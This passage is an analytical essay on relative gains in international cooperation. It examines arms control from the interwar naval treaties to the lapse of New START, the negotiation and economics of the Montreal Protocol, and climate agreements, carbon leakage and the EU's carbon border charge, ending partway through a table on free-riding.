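Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide such work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt.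 Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not also endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the war of 2003 would not have happened. The first claim is plausible, but the second is less certain, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have left him alone even if it had been sure that his weapons programmes had stopped.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction, and the naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors. Limits on soldiers and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that its safety depended on keeping the shortage secret. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the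 "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried that even France, a friendly country, would see that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

The Washington treaty of 1922 also shows how rivals can trade different kinds of advantages. According to Maurer, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. This left the United States with the larger fleet and Japan with the advantage in the waters near its home islands.

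### Did the agreements only record the balance of power?

Mearsheimer thinks rivals can agree when the terms roughly match the power they already have, and Maurer reports that other critics think arms control merely ratifies the existing balance. The foreword to Dodge's study is harsher. It endorses the strategist Colin Gray's claim that "arms control must fail" between hostile states, and repeats his joke that arms control follows soon after peace breaks out.

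Rivals reached some agreements in hostile times, which is a problem for Gray. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But these agreements were fairly shallow, since the signatories could keep testing underground and adding warheads. The INF Treaty went deeper, and by then relations were improving, as Gray would expect.

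The INF Treaty also seems to break the realist rule, because the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. A realist can answer that the American missiles were worth more because they could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet ones threatened America's allies but not America itself. That may well be right, but someone who chooses the measure after the signing can make almost any treaty look balanced. Inferring Grieco's k from a state's refusal has the same problem.

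Officials' aims before the talks are better evidence. In the ABM talks, the Pentagon believed it had a technical lead and asked for a four-to-one advantage, but the United States still accepted equal limits. The agreements fit the modest claim that rivals will limit weapons where neither has to accept falling behind. They also refute the stronger claim that a rival's gain rules out arms control, though few realists go that far.

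### Political change as an opening

The balance of power changed little between 1983, when the first INF talks broke down, and 1987, when the treaty was signed. Vaynman looks to domestic politics to explain the different outcomes. In her account, a government sees no point in a deal if it is sure its rival would cheat, and no need for a formal one if it is sure its rival will show restraint. It becomes more interested in an agreement when it is less sure, which can happen when the other side has a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest.

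Vaynman distinguishes two paths to an arms agreement. A government that used to trust the other side "hedges" by putting an informal understanding into writing, with light monitoring such as exchanges of information. A government that used to expect cheating "risks" an agreement, but only with intrusive inspection. It may do so even if it still thinks cheating is likely. For example, a deal may become worth trying when its estimate of the chance of being cheated falls from 90 percent to 60 percent.

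The INF Treaty followed the second path. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, but when Reagan's advisers met in Miami on 10 September 1987, they were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty three months after the Miami meeting.

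Gorbachev himself wanted an agreement, so this one case does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Political change can also end arms control. Coe and Vaynman note that it led Germany and Japan to abandon the naval treaties in the 1930s. Such cases are compatible with Vaynman's claim, which is about the average effect on new agreements.

### After New START

The last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it provided for on-site inspections, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

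Those talks did not produce a new limit. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026), Moscow says it offered to keep the warhead ceiling for another year if Washington did the same, but received no reply. The Americans wanted a better agreement that included China. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

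On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms at a summit in Shenzhen. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China has long insisted that the other two make large cuts before it accepts any limit.

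Equality, which settled the ABM dispute, is harder to define for three states. If each could deploy 1,550 warheads, China could more than double its arsenal, and the United States would face two rivals with twice as many warheads combined. If the ceilings kept today's proportions, China would have to accept lasting inferiority. Snidal found that concern for relative gains usually fades as more states take part, except in a world dominated by a few states. Talks that include China fall under that exception, and agreement is harder because each of the three states has to watch both of the others.

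## The ozone negotiations as a test

The Montreal Protocol is often cited as an example of successful environmental cooperation, but its negotiators were also defending competing industries. American and European officials argued over whose chemical companies would gain more, even though their governments were allies. The case therefore tests whether governments can protect a shared resource while they are concerned about each other's gains.

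Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, nonflammable, nontoxic gases. By the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and to make plastic foam and clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

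### A ban that helped foreign competitors

According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2011), the United States accounted for nearly half of world CFC use in those years. In response to the news, American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. Several other countries did the same, but the main European producers did not.

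Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. DuPont, the largest of them, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. After the ban, it had more capacity than it could use, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices did not rise for over a decade. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France continued to sell CFCs for sprays. The European Community (EC) became the world's leading producer, according to Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*.

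Grieco would expect a government to resent this kind of loss. But the American government kept the ban, which is hard to explain if it cared mainly about market shares.

The ban did not solve the ozone problem either. According to the Clinton White House's *Stratospheric Ozone*, world production of CFCs soon rose again as manufacturers found new uses for them. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed controls on those other uses, and DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. Pressure for controls eased when new scientific reports lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent.

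### A cap or a cut

In 1983 Canada, Switzerland and three Nordic countries, known as the Toronto Group, called for international limits on CFCs, and the United States joined them late that year. The group wanted other countries to restrict CFC sprays as the United States had done. The EC responded in 1984 by proposing a ban on new CFC production capacity instead.

Each plan suited its sponsors. A worldwide spray ban would have cost American companies almost nothing, since they had already lost that business, and would have made their European competitors lose it too. The EC's plan would have let companies run their existing factories at full capacity. Militello reports that the Toronto Group objected to the EC's plan partly because it would freeze market shares and hurt countries with little spare capacity.

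Suppose two companies each sell 60 units a year, but one could make 90 in its existing factories and the other only 60. Under a capacity cap, the first company could raise its sales by half, while the second could not grow at all. If both had to halve their output, they would remain equal, at 30 units each. The choice of rule therefore affects the companies' relative positions as well as the ozone layer.

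Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), that the EC relied largely on data and arguments from ICI, Atochem and the German company Hoechst. He also said that company executives often sat on official delegations, and that the Americans once came across an official EC instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was describing his opponents, so his account of their motives calls for some caution, though Sunstein also attributes the British position to concern for ICI.

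According to Benedick, European industry wanted to keep its dominant share of the market and to put off the cost of switching to other products. Only the first aim is about relative gains, since even a company with no foreign competitors would want to avoid the cost of switching.

In November 1986 the Americans proposed freezing CFCs and eventually cutting them by at least 90 percent, while the Europeans preferred a freeze alone. The treaty's 50 percent cut was a compromise. Sunstein quotes Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone regime and gives most of the credit for it to an "activist faction" of American officials who held to an extreme position for months while opposition grew at home and abroad.

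Some American opponents of the treaty made arguments that resembled Grieco's. Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, said that all countries should bear the same burden and that the treaty would fail unless many more joined. Other critics wanted the United States to refuse ratification until every nation accepted firm controls. Militello interprets this demand as an attempt to defeat the treaty by asking for the impossible. Officials who disliked regulation therefore had a reason to complain about unequal burdens even if they did not mind the inequality itself.

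### DuPont changes sides

American industry had its own reasons to want a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic CFC production. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew that without an international agreement, American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs.

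DuPont's own scientists also changed their assessment. In June 1986 two of them began to study how growing production would affect the ozone layer and found significant losses under almost every scenario. In September the Alliance, by then a coalition of about 500 producers and users, announced that it would accept international controls, and DuPont followed.

The company could also expect to make money. Maxwell and Briscoe report that substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. The substitutes were difficult to make, so there would be fewer competitors and higher profit margins. But nobody would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A treaty would create the market, and refrigerator makers would not resist much, because CFCs were only a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

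European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and was trying to outlaw its competitors' product. They had some grounds for this. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided in 1986 to revive the research. But it had stopped paying for that work in the early 1980s because the candidates were too toxic or too expensive. Another theory, that DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were running out, is unlikely, since Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates their expiry to the 1940s.

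DuPont was just as wary of the Europeans. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that no provision would give European producers a competitive advantage. The European producers accepted only limits that left room for some growth in output. Both sides therefore cared about relative gains, but they acted on that concern by bargaining over terms, as we would expect from Fearon's account of hard bargaining.

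Events after the signing are even better evidence that commercial position shaped policy. According to Falkner, DuPont and Atochem put much of their effort into HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, while ICI moved more decisively into HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not damage it. By the early 1990s most European governments were campaigning for an early end to some substitutes, such as HCFCs, and the United States had become more cautious. France was the exception, as one would expect from Atochem's choice. Italy fits less well, since its producer Montedison had also chosen HCFCs.

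### Terms that kept rivals within reach of each other

The protocol limited each country's consumption, not just its production, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Suppose country A makes 100 units, uses 60 and exports 40 to country B, which makes none. If a treaty only halved production, A could make 50 units and keep them all, leaving B with nothing. Under the protocol's formula, A's consumption is 60 and B's is 40, so a 50 percent cut allows A 30 and B 20. The total is still 50 units, but B can buy its 20 from any member willing to sell.

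The protocol also limited production, but less tightly, so a company could compete for export orders without taking supplies away from customers at home. This addressed the complaint that a cap would freeze market shares.

The EC won the right for its members to meet their consumption limits jointly, though their production limits remained separate. If one member cut consumption by 60 percent, another of the same size could cut by 40. Separate national limits on imports and exports would have been awkward for countries that were removing the trade barriers between them. In return, the EC and all its members had to join the protocol before they could use this right.

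No major producer had to start cutting while its main competitors stayed outside the protocol. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. In Militello's account, this meant that the United States and either the EC or six other large consumers had to ratify it.

Trade bans targeted the countries that might still stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to ban products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also agreed to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. From 1993, a member that exported CFCs to a non-member could no longer subtract those exports when calculating its own consumption.

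A trade ban mainly hurts countries outside the agreement, whereas polluting more to punish a cheat harms everyone. The ban also protects members' companies from competitors that still use cheap CFCs, so governments have a reason to carry out the threat. In a blog post that draws on the economist Scott Barrett, Jehn adds that the pressure increased as more producers joined, because non-members could then hardly obtain the chemicals.

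Developing countries had a different complaint. Industrial countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. The protocol let developing countries with low CFC consumption increase it for ten years to meet basic domestic needs, then gave them another ten years to halve it. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. It started with $240 million and had received $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group.

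The fund was a side payment that compensated poorer countries for the cost of switching, but it did not close the gap in technology. India worried about depending on foreign companies for substitutes. The industrial countries promised to make the technology easier to obtain, but they rejected compulsory licences, and that refusal protected DuPont and the other large producers. Maxwell and Briscoe count those producers as joint winners and the small ones, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. So some countries joined even though the treaty left their own companies further behind.

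### Why being cheated cost so little

The EPA estimated what the protocol would be worth to the United States. Sunstein gives these figures in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries also carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States carries it out alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

In Lipson's argument, a state should worry most about the outcome in the second row. For the United States, that outcome was still worth $1,352 billion more than if nobody acted.

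If the benefits of American and foreign cuts add together, the United States could have gained $2,202 billion (3,575 − 1,373) from foreign cuts alone if it had cheated.

| Net benefit to the United States ($ billion) | Others cut | Others do not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cuts** | 3,554 | 1,352 |
| **The United States does not cut** | 2,202 | 0 |

The United States was better off cutting ozone-depleting chemicals whether or not other countries did. It therefore faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and it did not need to trust other countries before acting.

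The estimates are open to doubt. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and only 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Results that distant depend heavily on the discount rate, and the analysts chose a low one. Sunstein adds that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. Acting alone would also have achieved less if production had moved abroad, as some did after the spray ban. But the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs even if the EPA had overstated those benefits fifty times over. An analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion and settled the argument between the EPA and the more sceptical budget office.

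The commercial stakes were tiny by comparison. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product. Even if European companies had taken the whole market for a century, the gap in sales would have been $100 billion, less than 3 percent of the net benefit that the EPA expected from the treaty. In Grieco's formula, k would have to exceed 35 for that gap to outweigh the benefit. Rivalry could well affect the terms, but a government that believed the estimates had no reason to let it prevent an agreement.

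These figures cover only the United States, and European governments did not act as if they had similar ones. They stressed that the science was uncertain. Benedick says Britain even stopped funding the Antarctic research team whose discovery of the ozone hole, published in 1985, had alarmed the public. The American chemical industry's trade association paid for the work instead. A low cost of being exploited can explain why the United States was willing to lead, but not why the Europeans resisted.

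Cheating was also fairly easy to notice. The world had fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers, and the Stimson Center cites a count of 15 manufacturers of all ozone-depleting substances. Companies already reported their production through a trade association before the treaty. Its members now report production, imports and exports every year, so officials can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

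Violations can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although the treaty had banned its production since 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal factories in China, and the Chinese government took action. By 2020, according to Jehn, the problem was largely under control. The illegal CFC-11 harmed the ozone layer, but slowly, and no country lost the ability to respond.

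### What the protocol achieved

Members have amended the protocol five times and repeatedly tightened its deadlines. It first covered eight chemicals and later more than 90. At a meeting in London in 1990, members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and the United States then moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. Every country has now joined. Sunstein reports that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by more than 95 percent and that their concentration in the atmosphere has been declining since 1994.

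More than 200 scientists from 30 countries contributed to the 2022 assessment. They concluded that the protocol was still helping the ozone layer recover. They expected it to recover around the middle of the century, but not until about 2066 over Antarctica.

This success does not settle whether the original treaty was deep. Downs and colleagues called it shallow because so many of the cuts came early, but the trend before signing suggests it was deep. In the mid-1980s DuPont's scientists expected CFC use to keep growing by several percent a year. At 3 percent, consumption in 1998 would have been 43 percent above its 1986 level, so halving the 1986 level meant a reduction of nearly two-thirds compared with the trend. Companies may also have made early cuts because they expected the treaty.

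Some economists argued that voluntary environmental treaties only record what governments would have done anyway, and that the evidence on CFCs supported this view. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion. If the treaty did change behaviour, the EPA's figures for the United States cannot be the full explanation, because governments that all had those incentives would not have needed a treaty.

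### Four explanations for one success

The ozone negotiations fit Lipson's argument well. A state that cut its CFCs while others cheated lost little, and it could usually find out what they were doing. But agreement would have been easy for other reasons too.

One reason is that substitutes turned out to be cheap, or at least a small part of the cost of what people bought. Some users needed no new chemical from DuPont. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Another reason is that the national benefits were large enough to make action worthwhile for the United States even if no other country followed.

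The third is profit. Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that regulation works best when it benefits the companies it regulates. They call such situations Stiglerian, after the economist George Stigler. In what they call Olsonian situations, after Mancur Olson, a few companies bear the costs while the benefits are spread over many people, so the companies organize but most of the people who benefit do not. CFC regulation became Stiglerian once DuPont and its large competitors expected to sell the replacements.

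American power is a fourth possibility, and the one Mearsheimer would probably stress. The United States had a huge market, and Congress was drafting trade restrictions against countries that did not accept controls. But the Americans had to settle for a much smaller cut than they had asked for.

Several scholars doubt that any single cause was enough. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects both a chemical company's search for profit and scientific consensus as explanations for the agreement. Maxwell and Briscoe think it took political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. That may be true, but with only one success and so many favourable conditions, it is impossible to tell which conditions were necessary.

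The large American benefit makes it harder to count ozone as support for Lipson. A state that gains by acting alone has nothing to fear from cheating, so its cooperation cannot show that good monitoring or a small possible loss overcame such a fear. The members signed in 1987 but took several more years to agree on a procedure for dealing with violations, which suggests that cheating was not their main worry. Lipson would expect this where cheating does little harm, but it could also mean that few governments were tempted to cheat.

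The CFC-11 affair is a better test, because some Chinese factories clearly found cheating profitable. Other countries kept complying with the treaty after the discovery, as Lipson would expect when a violation does little harm to those who comply. By then, however, they had replaced their CFCs and would have gained little by going back to them.

The same treaty covers methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers used to sterilize soil, so it can be compared with CFCs. Members could monitor its production much as they monitored that of CFCs, and a country that gave it up first faced no danger to its security. Lipson's two reasons therefore give no grounds to expect special difficulty. But American farmers lobbied hard, and members widened the exemptions to cover "significant market disruption", which delayed the phase-out by years. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful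 CFC phase-out*, contrasts this with the CFC phase-out, which was a best-case scenario for the producers. Jehn reports that methyl bromide was relatively easy to replace, so a lack of substitutes does not explain the delay well either. The comparison favours Oye and Maxwell, who would expect trouble when a few organized users bear the cost.

Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that countries behaved differently under the Helsinki Protocol, which limited sulphur emissions in Europe, than under the Montreal Protocol. They attribute the difference to geography, since the damage from sulphur depends on where it falls, while CFCs thin an ozone layer that everyone shares. This suggests that how benefits are distributed among countries matters even when both problems are environmental.

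Records of the negotiations could help separate the explanations further. If fear of cheating held governments back, their commitments should have become stronger after monitoring improved. If substitutes mattered more, the commitments should have followed technical progress. Falkner finds that the changes between 1988 and 1995 did follow the technological choices of producers and users quite closely. But new scientific findings arrived in the same years. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would withdraw completely from CFCs, less than a week after its senior managers learned that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere.

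Military uses of ozone-depleting chemicals could provide a test of the realist argument. If governments demanded more exemptions for military equipment than for civilian equipment that was equally expensive to convert, that would suggest they feared falling behind their rivals. If they treated the two similarly, that would suggest they cared mainly about cost.

The most useful test of Lipson's argument would be a pollutant that is easy to monitor and where cheating by one state would not endanger the others, but that is expensive to replace and not worth cutting unless other states cut it too. His two reasons imply that states would cooperate on such a pollutant, whereas the explanations based on cheap substitutes and large national benefits imply that they would not. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels fits that description much better than CFCs did.

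## Climate policy: an environmental issue where rivalry matters

Carbon dioxide is close to the test case that CFCs could not provide. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and a government that cuts emissions while others cheat does not become easier to attack, so neither of Lipson's two reasons to expect special difficulty applies. Yet climate agreements with firm limits have lost important members, and the one that nearly every country joined lets each government choose its own target.

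### The Senate's two conditions

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in May 1992, divided the world into industrial countries, listed in its Annex I, and developing ones. In 1995 its members agreed to negotiate new emission limits for the industrial countries only. The talks were due to finish in Kyoto in December 1997.

In July 1997, U.S. senators voted 95–0 for *S. Res. 98*, a non-binding resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. They opposed any agreement that would limit industrial countries' emissions without setting new commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. They warned of job losses, "trade disadvantages" and higher energy costs.

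Grieco would recognize the senators' worry about trade, but commercial rivalry explains their unanimous vote better than fear of a future attacker does. The United States had no military equal in 1997, and the developing countries the senators named were China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea, which was an American ally.

Commercial rivalry explains only part of the resolution. The word "or" joined its two conditions, so the senators would have rejected a treaty that badly hurt the United States even if it hurt every competitor just as much. A government with a k of zero would do the same. The senators also expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the industrial countries as early as 2015, and called those countries' exemption "environmentally flawed". Byrd said in *Statement of Senator Robert C. Byrd* that the protocol could damage American industry and still fail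 to deal with the threat to the climate.

Domestic lobbying mattered too. *US says, in effect, “screw our promises, screw the planet”*, an openly partisan history from All Our Yesterdays, attributes the vote to a well-funded corporate campaign that presented environmental agreements as a threat to American jobs and sovereignty.

The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from new limits. According to *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance*, the industrial countries wrote down their own targets in the final hours and handed them to the secretariat without further discussion, so the protocol's unequal terms did not come from careful bargaining among them. The American target was 7 percent below the 1990 level. In 1998, Barrett gave a projection that American emissions would be 4 percent above the 1990 level by 2000, so the target meant a cut of about 11 percent from the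 projected 2000 level.

President Clinton said he would not send the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate without "meaningful participation from key developing countries". In March 2001 his successor, George W. Bush, rejected it, objecting that it exempted countries such as China and India and would harm the American economy.

The protocol could still take effect if at least 55 countries ratified it, including industrial countries that accounted for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36 percent, so without it, holdouts with just over 9 percent could block the treaty. This gave Russia a strong bargaining position. McLean and Stone (2012), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, found that European countries ratified together and offered most of the other participants incentives, such as membership of the European Union. A government that put relative gains first would not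 have worked to rescue a treaty that left its largest competitor free of emissions limits.

### China's obligations and the Paris Agreement

The 1992 division looked less reasonable as China grew and became the largest emitter. But China's emissions per person were still well below America's, and the industrial countries had caused most of the earlier warming. Each side could therefore choose a measure that put the heavier duty on the other.

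Orgland (2020) argues in *Understanding the problem of relative gains in international climate change negotiations* that climate agreements fail mainly because they give countries unequal duties and transfer money to developing countries. He attributes the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen summit to China's refusal to offer real emissions cuts. He expects the problem to get worse as American dominance gives way to more direct competition.

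The timing fits this prediction poorly. American senators rejected unequal limits when their country was most dominant, yet the United States and China joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, when China was far stronger. Orgland could answer that the Paris Agreement required less. Each country sets its own contribution under it, so governments can join without accepting terms that favour a rival.

This makes the American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement harder to explain by relative gains. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026, a year after Donald Trump ordered the second withdrawal. A government that thought its target too demanding compared with China's could have weakened it instead of leaving. The decisions to leave and rejoin also followed American elections rather than changes in China's power.

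*Global Climate Politics after the Return of President Trump* (Colgan and Genovese 2025) places more weight on conflicts within countries. Owners of oil wells and coal plants have strong reasons to resist emissions cuts, while owners of coastal property and farms have reasons to want them. In its first 100 days, the second Trump administration rolled back more than 140 environmental rules, and in July 2025 Congress removed most of the clean energy support it had passed under Joe Biden. Concern about a rival's lead is not enough by itself to predict which policy a government will choose. A realist might say that the administration saw oil and gas as sources of national power, but it was also giving up ground to China in batteries and electric cars.

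### When emissions move abroad

Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions abroad that emission limits at home cause. Economists measure it as a rate:

Leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad / fall in emissions at home

Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes, partly because some steelworks close when they cannot afford the new carbon price. These steelworks made 2.5 million tonnes of steel a year and emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. Foreign steelworks now make that steel but emit 3 tonnes for each, which adds 7.5 million tonnes abroad. The country also burns less coal and oil, so world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more, adding another 6.5 million tonnes. Emissions abroad therefore rise by 14 million tonnes, a leakage rate of 14 percent, and world emissions still fall by 86 million tonnes.

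The move has made steel production dirtier, with 7.5 million tonnes of emissions abroad replacing 5 million at home. But a leakage rate of 14 percent is a modest loss for the climate policy as a whole. It is far more serious for the steelworkers, whose jobs have gone to a competitor. Leakage can therefore be a powerful political argument against a climate policy even when it only slightly reduces the policy's environmental benefit.

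Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found that most estimates of carbon leakage lay between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of 14. Studies of policies already in force have produced more mixed results. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2015 that the Kyoto Protocol raised the carbon content of committed countries' imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 percent, but Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence in 2019 that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing.

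Modellers usually estimate the effect of a substantial carbon price on unprotected industry, but in the years that the European studies cover, prices were often low and governments gave exposed companies many of their permits free. Steelworks also last for decades, so a few years of data may not include a company's decision to build its next one elsewhere. Researchers who compare regulated companies with unregulated ones cannot easily detect the effect of cheaper fuel, because it reaches both groups. The small effects found in Europe so far therefore do not show that a high price without protection would be harmless.

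### A charge at the border

The EU is now replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity, and entered its definitive phase in January 2026. Importers must pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions, less any carbon price the foreign producer already paid at home.

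Suppose a European permit costs €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and producing a tonne of imported steel emitted 2 tonnes. The full charge is €160. If the foreign producer has already paid €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes €100. The EU is phasing out free permits until 2034, so importers initially pay only a small part of the full charge.

The charge removes the disadvantage that European producers would otherwise face in their own market. It does not help them sell steel in countries without a carbon price, and it does nothing about leakage through cheaper fuel.

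Some trading partners, including India and China, have criticized the charge as protectionism, and Russia opened a dispute over it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, the EU promised the United States more flexibility in applying it. Other governments have adapted. Turkey passed a law in July 2025 that provides for its own carbon market, and Britain planned a similar border charge for 2027. A country that taxes its own steelworks' emissions keeps money that importers would otherwise pay to the EU, so it has a reason to set a carbon price even if it has no interest in the climate.

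*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studies a more general version of this approach, in which countries link cooperation on trade to cooperation on a shared problem. In theory, the link at best gives each country a reason to join if it expects the others to, so countries may still settle on the worse outcome. In the paper's laboratory experiments, the link could help or hurt, depending on how large the gains from trade were compared with those from solving the shared problem. A small country that sells most of its steel to Europe has good reason to adapt, but China and the United States have huge markets of their own and can retaliate.

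### Benefits that a rival shares

Relative gains could affect climate policy in another way, because a government cannot exclude a rival from the benefits of a cooler climate. Economists call such a good non-excludable. In trade, a government can offer a tariff cut to its friends and withhold it from a rival. Grundig (2006), in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, compared cooperation on climate, ozone and trade.

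Suppose a cut in emissions costs country A an amount c and is worth b to both A and its rival. A gains b − c and the rival gains b, so A falls behind by c however valuable the cut is. In Grieco's formula, A's utility is then (b − c) − kc, where k is the weight A gives to relative gains. A will make the cut only if b is greater than (1 + k)c, so concern for relative gains has the same effect as raising the cost by a fraction k. With k at 0.5, a cut that costs 10 has to be worth more than 15 to A.

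A treaty under which both countries make the cut closes the gap between them, but A is then tempted to cheat. If it cheats, it saves c, loses b, and gets ahead of the other country by c. In a single round, A keeps the treaty only if b is greater than (1 + k)c, the same condition as before. Having many countries involved helps less here than in Snidal's model because the good is public.

This surcharge does not by itself explain why climate has been more difficult than ozone, since nobody can exclude a rival from the ozone layer either. The EPA estimated that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring the United States benefits of about 65 times the cost. If rivals gained no more from those cuts than the Americans did, the cuts would have been attractive even with a k of 60. In Sunstein's comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, by contrast, Kyoto was expected to cost the United States far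 more than it would bring. A government in that position refuses even if k is zero. The surcharge changes a decision only when the benefit lies between c and (1 + k)c.

Purdon (2014) argues in *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics* that the payments to poorer countries involved in climate policy may lead some states to hold back resources for future emergencies, including their own adaptation to a warmer climate. States may also be less willing to sign an agreement that requires them to make a large side payment to a rival.

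Realism can also support cooperation. The Center for American Progress's *The Realist Case for Climate Change Cooperation* compares climate change to a hostile state and argues that threatened countries should ally against it, because the benefits now outweigh any difference in how much each country gains. This resembles Lieshout's point that a state facing destruction will accept an ally that gains more than it does. But climate change does not threaten every country equally or at the same time, and even a badly threatened country may hope others will make most of the effort.

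### Free-riding without rivalry

The hope of free-riding is enough to explain weak climate agreements, even if states don't care about relative gains. A state that free-rides benefits from emissions cuts that others make. It doesn't mind if a rival gains more, and it welcomes the rival's cuts.

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each gains 1 from every unit of emissions that any of them cuts. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country that considers only itself cuts 1 unit. Members of a treaty also count the benefits to one another, so in a treaty with m members, each cuts m units. If one member leaves, each of the others cuts one unit less.

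| Members of the treaty | What each member gets | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

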